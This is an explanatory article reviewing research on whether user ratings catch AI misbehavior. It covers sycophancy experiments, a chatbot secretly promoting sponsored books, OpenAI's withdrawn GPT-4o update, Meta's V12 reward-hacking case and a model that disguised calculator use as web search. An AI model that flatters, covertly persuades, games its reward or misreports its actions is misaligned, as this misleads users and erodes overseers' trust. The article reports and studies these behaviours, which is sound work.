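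## Do users without any loyalty mark down bad behavior?

To tell whether attached users are unusually forgiving, researchers need to know how other people rate the same misbehavior. In several experiments, people who had just started using a chatbot didn't lower their ratings when it behaved badly, either because they enjoyed the behavior or because they didn't notice it. They do seem to give lower ratings for some kinds of bad behavior, such as obvious fawning.

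### Less accurate but no less liked

Naveed and Fain made four personas from the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its instructions. The "objective" persona put accuracy ahead of agreement but had to stay respectful. The "soft-sycophantic" one avoided direct criticism, and the "hard-sycophantic" one agreed with users even when they were wrong. The fourth was the ordinary assistant, with no special instructions.

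On neutral general-knowledge questions, all four models scored between 53% and 54.3%. They differed when someone pushed back. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. In another, the model heard the same dispute from each side and could tell each person that they weren't at fault.

Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the personas and rated the persona on five-point scales. The last two columns show how many points higher they rated each persona than the objective one.

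| Persona | Correct answers under pressure | Disputes in which it cleared both sides | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants liked the most accurate persona least and trusted it about half a point less than the ordinary assistant. Their ratings of the ordinary assistant and the two sycophantic personas did not clearly differ, although accuracy under pressure fell from 59.6% to 8.7%. A company might therefore see approval fall after making its assistant more accurate in this way, or see no change after making it much worse.

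However, the participants may not have seen many wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on standard tests, not in the participants' own conversations. Policy questions rarely have a correct answer, and few people would press a false claim as stubbornly as the simulated user did. The instructions also changed the personas' tone, not just how much they agreed, so participants may have disliked the objective persona's tone more than its disagreement.

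The study had about 50 people per persona, so the lack of a clear difference doesn't prove that the ratings were equal. People were about 0.12 points less satisfied with the hard-sycophantic persona than with the ordinary assistant. Judging by the study's other margins of error, the true gap could be around 0.4 points, which is more than half the drop in satisfaction for the objective persona.

Another 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about a noisy neighbor, and revised them with feedback from one of the personas. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for those with the ordinary assistant. But an AI grader found no clear difference in the quality of the finished emails. On a task this easy, sycophancy may do so little damage that users have no reason to mark it down.

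### Agreement can be pleasant and harmful

Sycophancy can do more damage when people ask for advice about a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

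Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. (An earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), covered two of them, with 1,604 people.) In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those it endorsed felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. Yet they rated the AI's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

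These people had no history with the AI, so loyalty can't explain their ratings. Cheng and colleagues also found no clear sign that the effect on ratings depended on personality, attitudes toward AI or how much people used it. The other person in the quarrel bore some of the harm but did not rate the conversation.

People can like sycophancy without recognizing it. Participants often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and they enjoyed its support partly because they thought it was impartial. People would probably say no if a company asked whether they wanted flattery.

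In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told participants that the advice they were reading came from either a person or an AI, although an AI had written all of it. People rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced their view of the quarrel just as much. A low rating therefore doesn't show that the user resisted the advice.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, so the difference in ratings may partly reflect people's dislike of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* included a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without taking a side. In its three-week experiment with 1,364 people, participants assigned to an AI had up to 12 conversations with it about personal matters. They found the sycophantic AI more helpful than the neutral one, and the main results did not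 depend on how much participants had trusted AI advice beforehand.

In the experiment where just over half of participants chose the sycophantic AI over the alternatives, those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best. But they were no more likely than people who chose another AI to say their choice gave the most useful advice. A company that recorded only which AI people preferred might mistake feeling understood for getting good advice.

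### When users can't see the damage

People may also miss a large failure in their own work. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes an experiment in which 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning tried to repair two faulty models, one with a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. They achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot, but only 5% with the highly sycophantic one, which was indistinguishable from no improvement.

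The students' ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not clearly differ. Half the students noticed no difference between the chatbots, and only seven described anything resembling sycophancy. Some blamed themselves. One student thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. That student excused the chatbot as fully as a loyal user would, after using it for less than 15 minutes.

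A rating can fall when an assistant is right. Another student gave the less sycophantic chatbot a low score for reliability because it had corrected a mistaken belief that the student still held.

The students did sense that they had made less progress with the sycophantic chatbot and rated their own improvement lower, but their ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness and reliability showed no clear difference. The study was small, so it could have missed modest differences in those ratings.

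Some misbehavior is hard to see by design. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book to keep from a catalog in which a fifth of the books were randomly labeled as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. When they used a chatbot with secret instructions to promote those books, 61.2% did. Only 22% of that chatbot's users noticed any bias.

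Salvi and colleagues then offered participants a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between those the chatbot had steered and those who had used the search page. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds.

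Learning the truth changed some decisions, which partly supports the idea that people approve because they don't know what happened. But most people kept their choice, even though they had no loyalty to the chatbot. That may have been reasonable, since the sponsored books were selected at random and were probably no worse than the others, and many participants hadn't chosen one anyway. The decision also measured how much people valued the book, so they might have kept it while thinking much less of the chatbot.

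Ratings may fall a little when only a minority of users notice bad behavior. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) compared a neutral AI with two manipulative ones. For financial decisions, 97.5% of people called the neutral AI helpful, compared with 86.8% and 78.9% for the manipulative ones. The lowest rate is almost 19 points below the highest, though the paper describes the rates as comparable. Users of the lowest-rated AI were also the most likely to mention signs of a hidden motive, and 28.9% of them did.

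For emotional decisions, fewer than 10% of people mentioned a hidden motive in either manipulative AI. One was about as popular as the neutral AI, while the other was about 11 points less popular. People may therefore have disliked something about the less popular one's advice without suspecting manipulation.

### Ratings from real conversations

Experiments last minutes or weeks, and researchers choose what goes wrong. Sharma and colleagues instead used ratings that people had given Claude in ordinary use. Conversations that could distort a user's judgment got more thumbs up than average. This held across subject areas, so the difference was not only due to people giving higher ratings when they talk about relationships than when they write code.

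Examples from a separate set of Claude conversations suggest why users gave low ratings after acting against their own values but not after adopting a false belief. Users who came to believe in conspiracies thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and most never expressed regret. Users who sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written sometimes regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

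In these cases, users give a bad rating only if they recognize the harm and return to the conversation to report it. Someone who sends a breakup message and regrets it a month later may never go back. The low ratings therefore probably come from people who soon regretted what they did, and they leave out much of the harm that people discover later.

The comparison can't show that the risky behavior caused the extra approval, because Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. People who bring a painful problem to Claude may be more grateful for any help at all. The ratings also combine attached and unattached users, so they can't show how either group would react on its own.

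### Users who notice and object

People dislike some forms of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read a conversation between a chatbot and someone else. The readers then rated the chatbot's behavior and said how much they trusted it and would want to use it. The table shows correlations from two samples of about 290 people each, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

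| How the chatbot seemed | Trust | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fawning (excessive flattery, eagerness to please) | −0.26 and −0.34 | −0.18 and −0.23 |
| Uncritically agreeable | −0.01 and 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.07 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.24 and 0.25 | 0.29 and 0.32 |

The readers who saw more fawning trusted the chatbot less, but those who saw more uncritical agreement did not. This is worrying because agreement is what made people less willing to apologize in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. In the same experiments, whether the AI sounded warm or machine-like made no clear difference to how much it influenced people's view of the quarrel. A company that responded to complaints by removing the fawning compliments could improve its ratings while leaving most of the harm in place.

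These are only correlations, and someone who already distrusts a chatbot may be quicker to call it fawning. People may also spot flattery more easily when it is directed at someone else.

Even so, some people notice sycophancy in their own conversations. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Some users tested ChatGPT by proposing bad business ideas, which it praised. Others compared its answers with those of rival assistants, or noticed that it reversed its position when they reworded a question.

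About 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy, and about 10% was positive about it or similar behavior. Some people said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognize abuse or get through a mental health crisis. Their approval may have been well founded, even if the same behavior would harm somebody else. The percentages are rough because Noshin and colleagues estimated them by counting keywords. They also found the posts by searching for 73 terms related to sycophancy, so the collection can't show how many ordinary users notice it.

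These users could respond without giving a thumbs down. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Other users learned to skip the compliments, moved to a rival assistant or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Users whose custom instructions work may keep giving good ratings, and users who leave stop rating ChatGPT. So ratings could stay level even if many people had noticed the problem and minded it.

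### Which kinds of misbehavior should lower ratings?

Whether users without any loyalty mark down bad behavior seems to depend on whether they can see it, whether it is pleasant, and whether it harms them or someone else. The table applies these factors to some common examples. Its predictions about agreement, flattery and secret promotion draw on the studies above, while most of the others are inferences that nobody has tested directly.

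| Misbehavior | Can the user see it? | Is it pleasant? | Who bears the harm? | Should ratings fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | Yes | No | The user | Yes, at once |
| Giving the user code that doesn't run | Yes, once they try it | No | The user | Yes, unless users blame themselves |
| Gushing flattery | Usually | To some people | The user | Somewhat |
| Taking the user's side when they are wrong | Rarely | Yes | The user and others | No, and they may rise |
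| Claiming to have finished a task that failed | Only later | Yes, at first | The user | Only if the user rates it later |
| Secretly promoting a product | Rarely | Neither | The user | Perhaps slightly, after disclosure |
| Helping the user deceive or humiliate someone | Yes | Yes, to that user | Someone else | No, and they may rise |
| Writing code that exposes customers' data | Rarely | Neither | Someone else | No |

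The same act can belong in different rows for different people, depending on whether they check. A librarian who looks up an invented source will easily see that it's fake, while most people who skip that step won't notice. An act can also change rows over time, since a failed booking becomes obvious when the user arrives at the restaurant.

Users may not mark down bad behavior that harms someone else, even when they can see it clearly, and the person harmed can't rate the response. Someone who asks for a cruel message about a colleague can read it and be delighted. Grok's use grew while it was producing sexualized images of people, which fits this pattern, although promotion on X may explain much of the growth.

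Because a single score combines all these cases, approval can rise when several things get worse at once. Suppose an update makes an assistant rude in 2% of conversations, which lowers ratings there by 30 points, and too agreeable in another 20%, which raises ratings there by 5 points. The effect on average approval is:

(0.02 × −30) + (0.20 × 5) = −0.6 + 1.0 = +0.4 points

These invented numbers show how a company's score could improve after it releases an assistant with two kinds of misbehavior, even if it has no loyal users.

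### What is left for loyalty to explain?

Loyalty can keep a rating from falling only if the rating would otherwise have fallen. If neither attached nor unattached users notice a hidden promotion, both groups' ratings stay level, and loyalty isn't the reason. Its effect should therefore be clearest when misbehavior is visible, unpleasant and harmful to the user. Even then, researchers need to separate that effect from the excuses that everyone makes, like those of the students who blamed their own questions.

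When misbehavior is hidden, researchers can test whether loyalty softens users' reactions only after users learn about it, and the measurable effect may be small. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the share of people keeping their book fell by only five points when they learned the truth. If unattached users' approval fell by the same amount, attached users' approval could fall by at most five points less, unless it rose. A more serious deception would give researchers a better chance of seeing a difference.

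Loyalty might also help keep users from noticing misbehavior. Someone fond of an assistant may check its sources less often or dismiss a news report about it. A survey would then find that the user hadn't noticed anything wrong, and researchers would attribute the steady rating to ignorance when loyalty was partly responsible. To test this, researchers could record whether attached users open the sources an assistant cites as often as other users with similar questions.

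Anthropic may already have the data for a first comparison between attached users and others. Sharma and colleagues took conversations that users had rated and graded them for signs of attachment as well as for harm. Among conversations in which users regretted acting on Claude's words, the company could check whether users who seemed attached gave a thumbs down less often than the rest. Such cases are rare, and a single conversation is a poor measure of a lasting bond, so a small difference would be hard to interpret. A large difference would be the first direct sign from everyday use that attached users are less likely to mark down bad behavior.

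## Can approval data still warn that an assistant has gone wrong?

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in testing. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become too sycophantic. The company's approval data did not reveal the problem before launch, but user feedback helped expose it soon afterward.

### The update that passed its tests

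OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher information, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so it had to weigh favorable test results against a few testers' impressions. It launched the model because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

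*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the update, known inside the company as HH, stood out among several candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly, and employees set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. If the employees who spoke to the reporters are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI suggests.

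The decision to trust the numbers over the testers' impressions is understandable. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that a company may check hundreds of measurements before a release, and that AI researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. New models also often seem odd in ways that are hard to pin down, so a company that held back every model its testers found odd might release very few.

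Lambert also wonders whether the update was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the users in the A/B test may have been right to like it overall, and a serious fault in one kind of conversation didn't show up in the average.

### What users noticed after the launch

OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and spent the weekend monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

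According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT's most vocal users complained right away about its absurd flattery. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI does not say that average ratings fell, so the warning may have come from what a small number of people wrote, while the share of thumbs up stayed high.

A small test can easily miss complaints like these. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 10,000 complains publicly about flattery. A test with 20,000 users would produce about two complaints, which might go unnoticed. A full launch could produce 50,000, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Public complaints also let people compare experiences. Someone whom ChatGPT has called a genius may enjoy the praise less after seeing that many other users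 received it too.

But the complaints mainly revealed a sudden change. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic, yet users had been talking to GG for about a month without OpenAI withdrawing it.

An A/B test has a similar weakness if it compares each new version only with the current one. An assistant could become slightly more sycophantic with every update and still pass every test. To catch this, a company could also compare each new version with a much older one, or use the same test questions every time.

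After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try models early and give direct feedback. In its first statement on the episode, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

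### How loyalty shrinks a drop in ratings

A simple model shows how loyalty could hide a problem that users do notice and dislike. It gives the probability that a user leaves a thumbs up:

P(thumbs up) = 1 / (1 + e^−(L + Q − S × M))

*L* is the user's loyalty, *Q* is the quality of the assistant's answers, *M* is the amount of misbehavior, and *S* is the user's sensitivity to it. The table shows what happens to three kinds of user when *Q* stays at 0 and *M* rises from 0 to 1. The last column gives roughly how many people would have to leave a rating in each half of an A/B test for the company to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the drop in approval.

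| User | *L* | *S* | Approval before | Approval after | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 1 | 50% | 27% | 70 |
| Loyal, equally sensitive | 3 | 1 | 95% | 88% | 230 |
| Loyal, excuses half of it | 3 | 0.5 | 95% | 92% | 1,100 |

The equally sensitive loyal user minds the misbehavior as much as the neutral user does. The loyal user's approval falls by 7 points, compared with 23 for the neutral user, only because it starts so close to the maximum. A company that compared the two drops might wrongly conclude that its loyal users were more forgiving.

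Comparing odds avoids this mistake. For both of these users, the odds of not giving a thumbs up become 2.7 times as high. For the loyal user who excuses half the misbehavior, they become only 1.6 times as high, so this user really is more forgiving. The method depends on the formula being roughly right, and real users won't follow it exactly.

A large service can easily detect even the smallest of these drops. If only one user in 100 leaves a rating, the service would need about 110,000 users in each group, which is a tiny share of ChatGPT's weekly users.

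More data doesn't help if users don't notice the misbehavior or if they enjoy it. If they don't notice it, *S* is 0 and approval stays the same. If they enjoy it, *S* is negative and approval rises. With an *S* of −0.2, the neutral user's approval goes from 50% to 55%. A test with ten million people would measure that increase very precisely, which would make the company more confident in a bad update.

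### What does a three-point drop mean?

Even when a company is sure approval has fallen, it may not know why. In the ratings of Claude that Sharma and colleagues studied, the share of thumbs up fell from 83.5% in August 2025 to 81.2% in September, then returned to 83.7% in October. With about 43,000 rated conversations each month, chance would rarely cause a change of more than half a point. The dip could have come from a change in Claude, in what people used it for, or in which people left ratings.

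Over a longer period, approval rose while behavior seemed to get worse. The share of ratings that were thumbs up increased from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in July 2025, while conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions became more common in the same data, especially after May. Claude may well have improved in other ways, and the people leaving ratings may have changed, but someone who looked only at the ratings would have had no reason to investigate.

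Acting on every small drop in approval would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 5 of every 100 updates make an assistant seriously worse, and that approval falls by three points after 4 of those 5 and after 19 of the 95 harmless updates, perhaps because people dislike a new tone. Only 4 of the company's 23 alarms, or 17%, would be real. These numbers are invented, but a fall in approval will often justify reading more conversations without justifying the immediate withdrawal of an update.

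GPT-5 may have caused a false alarm of this kind. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, two months after its release, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, GPT-5 was sycophantic less often than GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media also found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Users may have had other good reasons to dislike it, such as its stiffness. But a company that took their disappointment as evidence of worse behavior could reverse a real improvement.

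### When higher approval is the warning

One of OpenAI's earliest warnings about ChatGPT's behavior came from people who loved it. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the New York Times that these emails alerted the company to behavior it hadn't seen before. A monitoring system that flagged only complaints would have missed them because they praised the chatbot.

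A rise in use by the heaviest users isn't clear evidence that an assistant is helping them, either. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 people to use it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may turn to it more often.

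Meta now treats unusually high predicted approval as a warning sign for its social chatbots. Nie and colleagues describe one version, V12, that was tested against the previous version. In comparisons based on real users' conversations, a reward model scored V12's answers higher 70.7% of the time, while successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%. On conversations from internal testing, V12 won only 43.7% of comparisons. When Meta gave V12 to real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth hardly changed.

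Meta concluded that V12 had learned to get high scores from the reward model more than to please people. It now aims for a win rate of about 60%, keeps it below 65%, and investigates any large gap between the two scores. These limits are based on only a few versions, so they may not suit other products. The live test showed that V12 was less engaging, not that it was harmful. If users had enjoyed a harmful habit of V12's, the predicted and actual figures could have risen together.

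### When the people who mind have left

Departure bias is the survivorship bias that arises when dissatisfied users leave. It can make a large fall in approval look like a rise. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users. Of the 600 who are attached to it, 95% approve, and of the other 400, 80% approve. The assistant's behavior then worsens, and approval falls to 93% among attached users and 50% among the others. The table shows the approval rate the company would measure in two cases, one where everyone stays and one where the 200 unattached users who disapprove leave.

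| | Before | After, if everyone stays | After, if 200 leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached users who approve | 570 of 600 | 558 of 600 | 558 of 600 |
| Other users who approve | 320 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 200 of 200 |
| Overall approval | 89% | 76% | 95% |

If the 200 leave, approval rises from 89% to 95%, even though the update made both groups like the assistant less. Measuring approval separately for each group doesn't solve the problem, because attached users' approval falls by two points while the other group's appears to rise from 80% to 100%.

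In this example, the company would notice losing a fifth of its users unless enough new people joined at the same time. ChatGPT and its rivals have grown quickly enough for new users to offset many departures.

The most direct solution is to keep counting everyone who was using the assistant before the update. Even if the company can't reach the 200 who left, it can work out the possible range. True approval is 76% if all of them disapprove, and 96% if they all approve and left for some other reason. If the company then reaches 50 of them and they all disapprove, approval can be at most 91%, only slightly above where it started.

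Following up with users who have left is hard, because most ignore emails from a service they have stopped using, and those who reply may be the angriest. People also leave for reasons unrelated to the assistant's behavior, such as finishing a project or finding a cheaper product. An A/B test helps account for these reasons, because they should affect both groups equally. If more people leave after getting the new version than after keeping the old one, the update is probably responsible.

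The test has to run long enough for people to leave. Meta's seven-day tests may be too short for someone to lose patience with a chatbot they use every few days. A company could instead keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for several months. This would cost money and deny that group any improvements. If the update turned out to be harmful, everyone else would have used it for months before the results came in.

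### Choosing whose ratings to compare

Surge AI's blind test of GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggests that hiding the models' names keeps people from choosing one out of loyalty to its name, but flattery can still sway them. A single answer also can't show how an assistant behaves over weeks of conversation.

It may help to have someone other than the user judge the answers. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes a prompt and chooses between the replies. If a user asks about a quarrel, a stranger has less reason to enjoy a reply that says the user was right. But the stranger also knows less about what happened and can't tell whether the advice later worked.

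New users are also a useful comparison because they have had no time to become attached. In the model above, a company needs ratings from about 70 neutral users per group to detect a problem, compared with 1,100 per group if it surveys the most forgiving loyal users. Tracking new users separately also keeps a growing number of loyal users from hiding a problem in the average.

But new users can miss problems too. Several experiments have shown that people new to a chatbot often don't rate it lower for agreeing with them too much or for misbehavior they can't see. They also rate it while it is still a novelty, and that appeal can fade within a month, as it did in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. Bad publicity can also keep away people who would object, so those who do join might still approve.

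A company could compare approval among users who are attached to the assistant with approval among everyone else, as pollsters compare MAGA and non-MAGA Republicans. It would have to assign users to these groups before an update and keep the groups fixed, because users can lose their attachment just as Republicans can drop the MAGA label.

No company is known to have published approval ratings divided this way. OpenAI's separate sycophancy figures for free and paying users use a similar division, but they measure the model's behavior rather than users' opinions of it. Paying is also a poor sign of attachment, since many people pay for an assistant because they need it at work.

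Even with a good measure of attachment, differences in approval between attached users and others would be hard to interpret. Attached users may talk about their relationships while others ask for help with code, so the updated assistant could misbehave much more often with one group. The company would need to compare reactions to similar misbehavior in similar conversations. It would also have to protect users' privacy, because measuring attachment means analyzing some of their most personal conversations.

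### Asking about specific conduct, and asking later

Specific questions can reveal a problem that an overall rating misses. Surge AI asked its evaluators about ten possible problems with each answer, including sycophancy and untruthfulness, and had them explain their judgments in writing. The explanations help show what bothered them. One evaluator complained that GPT-4o had offered validation without any constructive feedback. If Surge AI had asked only which answer people preferred, the more sycophantic model would have come out slightly ahead, and the results would not have shown that it was more sycophantic.

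This approach still depends on people recognizing the problem, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often mistook sycophancy for objectivity. A company could instead ask users whether the assistant mentioned anything they might have done wrong, which they can answer without judging whether it was biased. But few people will answer a long list of questions during ordinary use, whereas Surge AI's evaluators were paid to do so.

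The timing of the question also matters, since a user may not discover a failed booking until long after rating the conversation. *RLHS* (2025), a study of AI training, offers some evidence that delayed ratings are better. It compared models trained on immediate ratings with models trained on ratings that took simulated later consequences into account. The models trained on immediate ratings left people more satisfied at first, but the others scored higher in hindsight, were more useful and caused less regret.

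A company that asked real users to rate a conversation again a week later would face problems that a simulation avoids. Many wouldn't reply, and those who had left would be the hardest to reach. Some would have forgotten the conversation, and attached users would have had more time to think of excuses. Others, like most of the Claude users who came to believe in conspiracies, might still not know anything was wrong and so give another good rating.

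Delayed ratings also arrive too late to stop a bad launch quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing the April update after four days. If it had waited a week or a month for delayed ratings, hundreds of millions of people would have kept using the model.

### Checks that don't depend on approval

A company can also measure an assistant's behavior directly, without relying on users to notice or dislike flattery. After the April update, OpenAI began doing this for sycophancy in two ways. It scored each model's replies to a fixed set of messages likely to draw a bad response, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies to real users in A/B tests.

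OpenAI measures factual errors in a similar way. A language model with web access checks claims in answers to prompts typical of real use. When people checked the same claims independently, their verdicts matched the model's 75% of the time. In the disagreements, OpenAI found that the automated checker tended to catch more errors than the people did. By this measure, the share of claims containing an error was 26% lower for the main GPT-5 model than for GPT-4o.

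Automated grading is less trustworthy when a company also uses the scores to train the model. OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on scores for sycophancy. A model trained this way might learn to avoid the phrases a grader recognizes while remaining just as unlikely to disagree with users. Using a separate grader for the final test and having people check some of its decisions would reduce that risk.

OpenAI asked outside experts to help define a good answer in conversations about mental health. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that it worked with more than 170 of them on an update released that October, which reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. Clinicians can recognize a dangerous reply that a distressed user finds comforting. But a company has to know a problem exists before it can ask experts about it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that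 earlier in 2025 OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress in conversations. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including three who died.

OpenAI has since developed a way to look for problems before any user sees a new model, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Automated graders then check the new replies for misbehavior. After release, the company compares its predictions with what happened.

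The study analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with several versions of GPT-5 and tracked 20 kinds of bad behavior. The typical predicted rate was off by a factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate was 10 in 100,000 messages, the prediction might have been 15. The worst errors were about ten times larger.

The method would also have caught a new kind of deception before release. One model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Users who got a correct sum would have had little reason to complain, so their ratings would probably never have revealed the deception.

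The method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that sent a billion messages a day would still misbehave 5,000 times daily. The new model also writes only one reply in each conversation, so the test can't show how it would shape a long relationship with a user. The conversations come from people who used the previous version, so those who had already left are missing, and departure bias can affect the test even though it doesn't use ratings.

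Researchers outside OpenAI can make similar predictions from public data, though less accurately. When OpenAI used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, its predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. That could be accurate enough for outsiders to detect a large change in behavior without relying on OpenAI's account of it.

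User feedback is still needed alongside these checks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that it contains information language models can't detect. The researchers collected feedback that users gave during conversations, then had a model revise its answers using either that feedback or the conversation alone. A user may know that a program crashed or that a message hurt a relative, while a grader sees only a plausible reply.

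A company can also learn from users' complaints what its graders should look for. Within four months of people mocking the April update, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy in live conversations, including those with users who enjoyed the sycophancy.

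## What happens when an assistant is trained on the approval of attached users?

A company that misreads its ratings can correct the mistake by looking at other evidence, but if it trains an assistant on those ratings, the mistake becomes part of how the assistant behaves. Attached users might add a few points to every answer from their favorite assistant, or they might subtract fewer points than other people do when it misbehaves. Some kinds of training remove the effect of the added points, but none of them corrects for the smaller deductions.

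### Why a loyalty bonus cancels and an excuse doesn't

The earlier formula for side-by-side choices is called the Bradley–Terry model. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) notes that it began as a way to rank competitors in sports. In this model, how often people choose one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. A lead of one point means people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time.

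To find the scores, training computes a loss for every choice in the data:

loss = −log P(the chosen answer beats the other)

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores that answer two points below. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the total loss, so answers that people often choose end up with higher scores.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, point out that choices determine these scores only up to an added constant. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.) A fixed loyalty bonus, *L*, therefore disappears when both answers come from the same assistant:

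(score of A + L) − (score of B + L) = score of A − score of B

When attached users excuse an assistant's flaws, their leniency carries over into a reward model trained on their choices. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one contains an invented source, and that neutral users subtract one point for it while attached users subtract half a point. Neutral users would then choose the flawed answer 27% of the time, and attached users 38% of the time. A reward model trained only on attached users' choices would penalize the invented source half as much as neutral users do.

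The bonus from a user's attachment cancels out only if both answers get it equally. Someone who loves an assistant's warmth may give the bonus to the warmer answer, and the reward model will then learn to score warmer answers higher.

A thumbs up or down rates a single answer, so the bonus stays in the data. In the earlier example of a logistic model, loyal users who minded misbehavior as much as anyone still gave a thumbs up to 88% of bad answers, while neutral users gave one to only 50% of good answers. If the bad answers went mostly to loyal users, a reward model that couldn't distinguish the two groups would score bad answers above good ones. This could happen in practice, since Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with stronger signs of attachment were also more likely to have the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

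A reward model given the whole conversation may be able to identify loyal users, for example from pet names. It would then add the bonus to every possible reply in that conversation, and the bonus would cancel again if training compared several replies to the same message. Meta's training on hearts compared replies this way and chose the best of four.

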